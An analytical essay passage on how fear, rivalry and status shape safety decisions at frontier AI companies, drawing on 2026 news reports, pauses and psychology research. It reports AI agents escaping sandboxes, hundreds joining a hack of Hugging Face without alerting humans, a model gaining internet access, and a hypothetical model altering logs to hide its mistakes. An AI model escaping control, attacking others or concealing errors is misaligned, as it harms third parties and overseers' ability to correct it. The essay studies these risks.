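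### People who choose the hours, and leaders who choose the date

Workers with 100-hour weeks repeatedly told The Wall Street Journal that they kept those hours by choice, though many also felt worn down, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained that "you don't want to let ideas go unexplored". Lambert similarly said that core staff at OpenAI often seem to love what they do, and "when you love it, it doesn't feel like work".

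Enjoying the work probably protects people from some of the harm. Someone who works late out of curiosity may be less likely to become detached or resentful, which are part of burnout. But enjoyment probably doesn't replace sleep. People who feel good about their work may be even less likely to notice that they are slowing down than the Pennsylvania volunteers, who noticed little. A willing team can also make it hard for a less willing colleague to refuse long hours. So love of the work is a better answer to the claim that AI staff are miserable than to the claim that they make mistakes.

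The commercial explanation is harder to dismiss. In the GPT-4o case, leaders appear to have chosen the date because they wanted to get ahead of Google, and there is no sign in the reporting that they chose it because they were exhausted. The testers' long days followed from that choice. The same may be true of OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025, when leaders ordered staff to put improving ChatGPT first. In such cases, commercial incentives shorten the testing window, and tiredness is one way the short window can then make the tests worse.

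If GPT-4o's testers had slept eight hours a night for those nine days, they would probably have made fewer slips, but they could have worked at most 16 hours a day instead of 20 and might have finished even less of the testing. More evaluators would have helped, but delaying the launch would have helped most, and only the company's leaders could do that.

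## Fear of catastrophe

Some of the people who build frontier AI are afraid that it will kill everyone, and in September 2026 several said so publicly under their own names. Jacob Coxon, 27, drew the most attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that executives and senior researchers who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

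Days later Coxon told the BBC that there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term unless companies slowed down soon. He said some colleagues were making backup plans and had thought about buying rural property in case society became unstable. These details come from a second-hand account of the interview, The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

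Coxon's resignation is fairly good evidence that he was sincere, because it cost him money. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. The resignation is much weaker evidence about safety decisions, because Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would in the future, since a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners".

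### What other developers said

Two senior Anthropic researchers backed Coxon within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *They’re playing with our lives* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he thought the risk from current models was low, but that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling systems that surpass people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

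Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had been more tentative. Hours before Coxon resigned, Clark wrote about wondering for the first time "if things are moving too fast", admitted being unsure, and suggested that the field should work out what a successful pace would look like. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reproduced the post along with much of a CNN report from 16 September. An employee at a leading AI company told CNN that fears about what AI could do to humanity kept them up at night. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that staff were "actually just f**king scared" and that this was not marketing.

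Thomas had a reason to deny it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people had read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a calculated attempt to sell AI through fear.

The developers were afraid because, over several months in 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from their sandboxes. About 700 joined one agent in hacking the software platform Hugging Face. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

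By November some of the worry was about particular models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which seems to conflict with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true if executives worry in general but know less about particular test results.

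None of this shows how many developers are afraid. "Many employees" could mean 50 people or 2,000. A researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN that most people in the community would admit some chance of AI killing everyone, but a person can believe that without being afraid. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cited, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That survey covered the wider field and asked respondents how likely they thought the outcome was, not how they felt about it.

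Hubinger's 10 per cent is a belief about the world rather than a psychological pressure, since even a calm person who held it would want a great deal of testing before any release. Thomas and CNN's sleepless employee described a feeling, Hubinger mostly described an estimate, and Clark described a doubt. Beliefs and feelings can also strengthen each other in a small community. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) sketched a typical Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day and spends nights and weekends discussing it with people who are just as absorbed. If many such people agree, they may not have reached their views independently.

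### Insiders who disagree

Richard Socher runs Recursive, a start-up trying to build AI that improves itself, which is what Coxon fears. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in December Socher dismissed "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios" that he said people sometimes disguise as research. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called claims that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change, but later offered to help with safety measures proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

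Socher and Huang both stand to lose a lot of money if governments slow AI down, so motivated reasoning could affect them too. Delangue's point is stronger than it sounds, because pretraining researchers see up close how quickly models improve, but their work gives them no special knowledge of whether governments will respond or how a catastrophe would unfold. Hubinger and Marks work on the control of AI systems, so Delangue's comparison weakens their warnings less.

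### A test result two weeks before release

Suppose a researcher is testing a model that the company plans to release in two weeks. In 3 of 200 simulated office tasks, the model alters a log to hide its mistake. That is 1.5 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. The researcher already thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and finds the result frightening.

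Fear may make the researcher more cautious. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, tested this in four studies. In one, people chose between two ways of fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In the usual version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Generally fearful people tended to prefer the certain outcome, while generally angry people preferred the gamble. In another study, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger, and frightened participants made more pessimistic estimates of risk than angry ones.

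Lerner and Keltner's explanation was that fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, whereas anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. Emotions made the most difference when it was unclear how predictable or controllable an event was. Three altered logs out of 200 are similarly unclear. A frightened researcher may treat the true rate as closer to 4 per cent than to 1 and ask for a delay and 2,000 more runs, while an angry one might already feel sure of the answer. If the rate stayed at 1.5 per cent, the extra runs would narrow the plausible range to about 1 to 2 per cent.

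The finding has held up reasonably well. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) ran a similar experiment on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 136 results from 9,544 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation between people. The results differed a lot from study to study, for reasons the analysis could not explain.

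I would expect caution to be the most likely effect on the researcher's own recommendation.

Someone who fears a rival more than their own model may see a quick release as the cautious option. Coxon's account of OpenAI and Anthropic fits this. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized" the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well and raced anyway. If he is right, greater fear has not made Anthropic the slower company.

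### Narrowed thinking

Fear could also make the same researcher's investigation worse. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that people, groups and organisations all tend to respond to threats by taking in less information, relying on familiar responses and concentrating control in fewer hands. This can work well when the threat is familiar, because the practised response is often right, but it works badly when the situation is new.

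The frightened researcher might just rerun the same 200 tasks, since the team always does that with an odd result. The manager might move the decision to a small meeting of senior people, leaving out the engineer who knows how the logging software works. Everyone would look busy and serious, but nobody would ask the important question of whether the model hides mistakes in other kinds of work.

Staw and colleagues were reviewing earlier research, but some later laboratory work supports their claim about habit. In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) had some volunteers hold a hand in ice-cold water while someone watched. All the volunteers then learned to choose between actions that earned two different foods, and ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. Unstressed volunteers switched away from the action that had earned that food, but stressed volunteers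 kept choosing it. Choosing between foods is very different from evaluating an AI model, and cold water causes stress without causing much fear of catastrophe.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack only partly fits the theory. The theory would predict that the company would narrow its sources of information, but it widened them by bringing in outside researchers to investigate. However, it gave few details about a separate intrusion by its agents into its own systems, NPR reported. This is weak evidence of rigidity, because lawyers or security staff could have had good reasons to withhold details.

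### Seeing danger and nothing to do about it

The researcher might instead put the result in an appendix and try not to think about it. Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain when people do this. According to Witte, people first judge how severe a danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they then judge whether any action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think so, they try to control the danger; otherwise they try to control their fear, for instance by avoiding the subject or denying that there is a problem.

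A researcher's decision to report a worrying result may depend less on how afraid they are than on whether reporting it seems likely to change anything. The researcher will probably report it if the company has delayed a launch for such a result before. If the leaders have already booked the launch event and a rival will release a similar model next month, reporting it may seem pointless.

Coxon described a temptation of this sort when he asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. He later said he had resigned partly because he felt hopeless about the future. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had failed to explain what anyone was supposed to do. If Witte is right, a warning without that explanation might lead readers to look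 away. But Coxon did suggest some actions, including agreements between American companies on the pace of development, and in posts quoted by NPR he said he was optimistic about coordination. He also acted very publicly despite his hopelessness.

The best evidence against the avoidance claim is *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of fear appeals, which are messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one ended up further in that direction than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could do something effective, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances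 in which fear appeals backfired.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) analysed only experiments that varied both the threat and the effectiveness of the recommended action, and that measured what people actually did. In the six studies that qualified, raising the threat changed behaviour only when people also had an effective action available.

Tannenbaum and colleagues have far more data, and their result makes it hard to maintain that fear without reassurance usually does harm. It does not quite settle the question for AI staff, who may have fewer effective actions available than most participants in these experiments did. A leaflet about smoking may leave out advice on quitting, but its readers know that quitting is possible. A researcher may think that leaders will ignore a test result and that another company would release a similar model anyway. A credible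 way to stop a launch would probably make frightened staff more useful. It seems less likely that fear alone makes most of them ignore the risks.

No study has followed AI evaluators as they respond in any of these three ways. One person could respond in all three within two weeks, by asking for a delay, spending the week rerunning the usual tests, and giving up when the manager refuses the delay.

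### What happens when frightened people leave

The researcher could also resign. If the most frightened people are the most cautious, and they leave, those who remain will be less cautious on average. Benjamin Schneider's *The People Make the Place* (1987) argues more generally that people join organisations that suit them and leave those that don't, so the staff become more alike over time. Schneider and colleagues (1998) studied about 13,000 managers at 142 organisations and found that managers within the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. That fits the theory, but hiring alone could produce the same pattern.

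How much caution a company loses when worried staff resign depends on where they worked. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, 200 of whom would push to delay a release after an ambiguous test. If 20 of those 200 resign and their replacements are as worried as the average employee, the worried share falls from 20 per cent to 18.4, which would change few decisions. But if a ten-person evaluation team has four such members and three of them resign, only one or two people might be left to argue for the delay, even after the three are replaced. Coxon worked on pretraining and had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his departure probably did little to make its release decisions less cautious.

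Nobody has published a comparison of the views of people who left frontier AI companies with those of people who stayed. Even the reasons people leave can be unclear. CNN (2026) reported that when the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say why he was going. The indirect evidence suggests that many frightened people stay. Hubinger, Marks and Thomas all wrote as current employees, and Mills found widespread alarm more than two months after Coxon had left. Companies can also recruit worried people. OpenAI announced that Christiano, a researcher who had warned that an irreversible loss of control could come very soon, was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

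The most consequential departure came earlier. *Gambling with our lives*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, points out that Anthropic began when OpenAI employees who were worried about safety left. The move took cautious people out of OpenAI and gave them their own company, but it also created a powerful competitor. Coxon now says that Anthropic "largely initiated" the race to build AI that improves itself. Whether the split made the industry safer depends on what OpenAI would have done if they had stayed, which nobody can observe.

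A public exit can also put outside pressure on companies and governments. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and lawmakers from both American parties responded. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also proposed placing independent watchdogs inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed.

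It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The Hugging Face attack, a letter from more than 1,300 AI employees and OpenAI's pause in training had all come first. The Associated Press reported that on 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But The Straits Times reported that same morning that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to suspend development. Either way, Sanders is unlikely to have thought of the legislation overnight. The posts may have won the bill more attention, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

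Staff may have less influence in future whether they stay or leave. Some told CNN that their bargaining power would shrink as AI became better at improving itself, because companies could replace many of them with models. Companies would then have less to lose if an employee resigned, or if they ignored one who stayed to argue.

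## Fear of losing to a rival

Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff understood the danger and raced anyway. The usual justification is race reasoning, the argument that one must move fast because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Careful people find this persuasive because they already worry about the danger. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions has a safety reason to care who builds it first, and may conclude that the responsible thing to do is hurry.

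OpenAI's founders had feared Google from early on. Around 2017, the company sought far more computing power than it had originally planned. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalled in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that its researchers believed they needed it to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

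Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project for a similar reason. They feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, a sensible fear given what they knew. But in 1942 the German army gave up hope of building a bomb in time for the war. When the Allies learned in late 1944 how little the Germans had done, almost everyone at Los Alamos kept working. Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left because of the news. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

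### A worked example

Suppose a company can ship a new model now or test it for another month. If p is the chance that a rival ships first during that month, and L is the loss if it does, the expected loss from waiting is p × L. If q is the chance that the model does serious harm without the extra testing, and H is the size of that harm, the expected harm from shipping now is q × H. For simplicity, this example assumes that a month of testing removes the risk completely. The numbers below are invented, and H is 100 throughout.

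| What the leader believes | p | L | q | Cost of waiting | Cost of shipping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is probably not ready | 0.2 | 20 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 | Wait |
| The rival may well be ready | 0.4 | 20 | 0.05 | 8 | 5 | Ship |
| Losing to this rival would be terrible | 0.2 | 30 | 0.05 | 6 | 5 | Ship |
| Our model is probably fine | 0.2 | 20 | 0.03 | 4 | 3 | Ship |

If L is 20 and q is 0.05, shipping becomes the better choice once p passes 0.25. If p is really 0.2 but a frightened leader believes it is 0.4, the leader will ship the untested model, despite caring about harm as much as before and doing the sum correctly.

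If the chance really is 0.4, a calm person would ship too. Fear matters only to the extent that it changes the estimates, so detecting it requires knowing both what the leaders believed about the rival and what they had good reason to believe.

L is the easiest of these numbers to get wrong. If it stands for lost customers, shipping first may prevent most of the loss. But if it stands for the harm that a careless rival's model would do, shipping first does not stop the rival from shipping a month later. If being first would prevent only half of that harm, L should be 10. The expected loss from waiting is then 4 even when p is 0.4, so the company should wait after all.

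The rival can do the same calculation, so if two companies each think the other has a 40 per cent chance of shipping within the month, both will ship untested models, and each will take the other's launch as proof that it was right to hurry. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone risks losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models such a race, with each team choosing how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, the danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much each team minds losing to the others.

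### What rivalry adds to competition

Psychologists who study rivalry define a rival as a competitor with whom a person has a history, so that beating them matters more than the prize alone would explain. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments in which people facing rivals were more willing to use deception and unethical negotiating tactics, and to misreport their own performance, than people facing other competitors. It also reports that players in Serie A, Italy's top football league, received more yellow and red cards in matches between rival clubs.

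The football result is more realistic than the experiments, since the players had careers at stake. However, cards measure what referees punish, and a referee who expects trouble in a local derby may show one sooner. The experiments avoid that problem, but they used brief tasks with small stakes. Cheating also differs from taking a risk with other people's safety, which a person can do while believing it is right.

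Rivalry can also make people try harder. In *Driven to Win* (2014), Kilduff found that members of a running club ran about five seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race. At an AI company, that extra effort would improve safety if rivals competed over who had the better safety record, but most of the public contests are over test scores, users and release dates.

Rivals near the top may find it especially hard to cooperate. In *Ranks and Rivals*, Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez (2006) asked people to imagine competing against someone ranked next to them. People were less willing to accept an arrangement that benefited both sides when they were ranked second and their rival third than when they were ranked 202nd and their rival 203rd. A joint slowdown by the leading AI companies would be an arrangement of this kind, though the study tested only hypothetical choices.

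Research on competitive arousal, a heightened desire to win that a contest itself produces, comes mostly from auctions. Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) developed the idea to explain why bidders exceed their own limits. In *The Desire to Win* (2010), Malhotra questioned people during online auctions and found that the wish to win for its own sake was strongest when bidders faced both a head-to-head rival and a deadline. Malhotra then varied the emails telling bidders they had been outbid. Emails that stressed winning led to more bidding, but only when bidders faced both rivalry and time pressure. In a laboratory study, the desire to win helped explain why people overbid.

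A launch timed to beat a known competitor involves both a rival and a deadline. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's conference, for example. But a bidder decides alone in seconds, while a release usually takes weeks and involves written reports and several people who can object. None of these studies shows how much of the effect would remain after that process. They make it plausible that leaders overvalue beating a particular rival, which would raise L in the worked example.

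### OpenAI's "code red"

In early December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. Google had released Gemini 3 the month before, and it was very well received. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that Gemini's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by Google's third-quarter results. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell in November, the second monthly fall that year. There were also rumours that several of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had failed to produce better models.

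Altman reportedly thought of a new competitor as something like a pandemic, to fight before it could spread, and has said that "you just don't let any competitor get oxygen". During its code red, which was due to last eight weeks, OpenAI postponed advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, work on agents. It released GPT-5.2 in mid-December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the model had been in development for months and that the code red had not directly determined its release date, though the extra resources had helped.

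Kahn and colleagues did not report that OpenAI had shortened any safety test or moved anyone off safety work. The company mainly postponed projects meant to make money, and delaying agents might even have reduced risk. Safety teams may still have lost computing power or attention while the company concentrated on ChatGPT. Showing this would require knowing whether staff had less time to test GPT-5.2 than earlier models.

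It is also unclear how much fear contributed to OpenAI's code red. An employee who worked on ChatGPT described the mood as focused rather than panicked. OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, as Axios noted that week, so even a calm chief executive would have had good reason to react when a rich competitor started catching up. The code red is good evidence that the company was under competitive pressure, but weak evidence that fear distorted anyone's judgement.

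OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude. Google had declared its own after ChatGPT appeared, and then reorganised its AI work, which eventually produced the model that alarmed OpenAI.

### Can one company slow down alone?

In a July 2026 petition, AI company employees wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down on its own. Within three weeks, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down on its own, at least in part. A two-week pause had ended, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

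OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused development over safety, Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's rules already committed it to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" threshold, and it believed Astra had done so. Anthropic did not pause its own development at the time. It had defended its safeguards with a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web.

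OpenAI does not seem to have lost customers by being the first to pause its largest training run. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the pause. A week later, heavy use of the model had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Any loss from the pause would show up later, though, in the model that run was meant to produce.

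OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). It would help to know what the cost was, because losing a few weeks of progress would affect the next decision to pause very differently from losing a major customer.

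On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no particular incident had prompted it, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and Anthropic was moving more than 100 staff to safety, Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

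The claim that no company can slow down alone is false if taken literally. Anthropic's delay is a better counterexample than a pause prompted by an escaped agent, because staff and investors can easily understand why leaders would stop after an escape, and Anthropic delayed without one.

The weaker claim that no company can slow down alone for long enough to solve a hard safety problem may still be true. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and much of its other work continued. The harm to a company probably doesn't grow steadily with the length of a delay. Six weeks may do little harm if rivals release new models every few months, while a year could mean missing a whole generation of models and losing customers and researchers. No frontier company has paused for a year, so the evidence from 2026 can't show whether the claim is true.

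There is also some reason to doubt how much companies want outside help with slowing down. If competition is what stops them, they should welcome rules that bind everybody. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York state legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. This is weak evidence at most, because a company could sincerely oppose a badly written state bill and still want a national or international rule.

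### Proposals for shared limits

In his 6 September essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry adopted shared safety standards.

He also explained that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw this as the only way to remain at the frontier. He stressed that he was not saying that greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice. This is unusually candid race reasoning. OpenAI can keep the promise to hold back and still stay at the frontier as long as pauses are short. It is less clear which it would put first if safety required it to fall clearly behind.

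At a staff meeting that same week, Altman discussed a possible voluntary agreement with rival companies to pause. In November, Pachocki proposed that such an agreement could define its limit using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Each company would promise not to go below a given perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

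Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, addressed this on 30 November by proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin noted that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Without those details, a company that fears its rivals will cheat has almost as much reason to race as before.

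Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan raised three problems with basing a limit on loss: it leaves out what a model learns through reinforcement learning after pretraining, companies could game it, and a cap on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

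Even an imperfect measure might reduce exaggerated fear, because companies would no longer have to guess how far ahead their rivals were. In the worked example, good data could lower a leader's estimate of p from 0.4 to 0.2, but it could also raise it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that in their model the danger increased as teams learned more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors but thought shared safety measures mattered more.

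In the model, teams judge their chances correctly from what they know, so it leaves out the leading team that fears its rivals more than it should. Whether openness helps in practice depends largely on whether companies now tend to overestimate or underestimate their rivals, and there is no good evidence on which they do.

### When the rival really is close and less careful

Fear of losing to a rival is sometimes a good reason to keep building. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the safety practices of xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were far behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the gap was growing, Axios reported. The Chinese companies had published no safety framework. If one of the less careful companies were about to build a far more powerful model than anyone else's, stopping could be a serious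 mistake for the more careful ones.

A leading company can also use its models for protection. Pachocki considered this the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop other people's rogue agents. He added that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a harder line in September 2026, saying the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

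These arguments are reasonable, and being afraid of a rival does not make someone wrong about it. But they depend on the rival being both close and less careful, and close rivals are not always less careful. OpenAI declared its code red mainly because of Google, and Coxon described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing each other. All three were in the Institute's more careful group, although even Anthropic, which had the best overall score, got only a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe. The less careful companies were mostly further behind, which lowers p. That may be changing, as Axios reported that Chinese models with freely available weights were closing the gap.

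Hurrying can also remove the safety advantage that was supposed to justify it. Suppose, more realistically than before, that a month of testing would cut the chance of serious harm from a company's model from 5 per cent to 1, while a careless rival would release a similar model at 5 per cent. If H is 100, the expected harm is 1 from the tested model and 5 from the rival's. If the company skips the testing to release first, the expected harm from its own model is also 5.

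## Status, identity and money

People who work for rival AI companies also compete with one another. In mid-2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers to rivals. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind most language models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who has a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic. Google had brought Shazeer back only two years earlier, in a deal that The Wall Street Journal valued at about $2.7 billion. An executive recruiter told Axios that the moves were partly about money and partly about "some ego about changing the world".

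### What confers standing

Pay is the most visible measure of status. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. Hardly anyone needs the second $125 million, so an offer of that size is also a sign to the rest of the field of how highly a company rates someone.

Some of the interest in money is ordinary concern about financial security. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Some researchers expect AI to take over part of their work, which would make the next few years their best chance to earn. According to one of Axios's sources, Dario Amodei has worried that new recruits are joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

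Top researchers also ask for computing power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information in July 2025 that recruits used to ask how big their role would be, but now wanted "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", the chips used to train models. A large allocation shows that a company trusts a researcher, but it also affects whose ideas get tested at full scale. A researcher who fights for more chips may care about rank, or may just want to find out whether an idea works.

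Results, especially public rankings, are another source of pressure. Users of the site LMArena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena rank earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study published that month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Testing many versions and publishing the best score inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the top one would score about 20 points too high on average.

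Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the results were released, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that they "were fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. The episode concerned marketing rather than safety, but it shows how much a team's standing can depend on a score, and that some people will manipulate a test to raise their score.

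A reputation for intelligence matters too, though it is harder to document. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that he wanted to build "the most elite and talent-dense team in the industry". People whose colleagues were chosen on that basis may feel they have to keep proving they belong, which could be one reason imposter syndrome ranked so high in Greenberg's survey.

### Does safety work earn less respect?

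People often assume that safety researchers rank below those who make models more capable. The best-documented example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In July 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

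Pay is harder to compare. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. The salary is far less than Deitke's reported $250 million package, but the advert didn't give the value of the shares, and very few capabilities researchers are paid as much as Deitke. A fair comparison would need the pay of safety and capabilities staff at the same level in the same company, which no company has published.

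Safety papers may even have an advantage among academics. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found in 2024 that they made up only about 2 per cent of AI research but received about twice as many citations as the average AI paper. Citations may count for little, though, when a company decides who gets chips or a promotion.

Safety staff at one leading company had trouble getting resources in 2023 and 2024, but there is no good evidence on whether colleagues across the industry respect safety staff less. This may have changed since OpenAI revised its performance reviews and Anthropic began moving staff into safety work. Companies that make such changes at least want safety work to carry some prestige, though their staff may not see it as prestigious.

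### A lead judges their own model

Suppose a team lead at a frontier AI company has designed a model that remembers what its users tell it. Ten days before launch, an evaluator reports that in 6 of 120 attempts, an attacker got the model to reveal something that another user had told it in confidence. The attack requires odd wording that few people would think of. A proper fix would take six weeks. The team could remove the memory in three days, but it is the feature the lead is proudest of. The lead also has $8 million in unvested shares, which the lead will receive only by staying at the company.

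A calm outsider could reasonably recommend delaying the launch, launching without the memory, or perhaps releasing to a few customers. The lead has to make the same recommendation about their own work.

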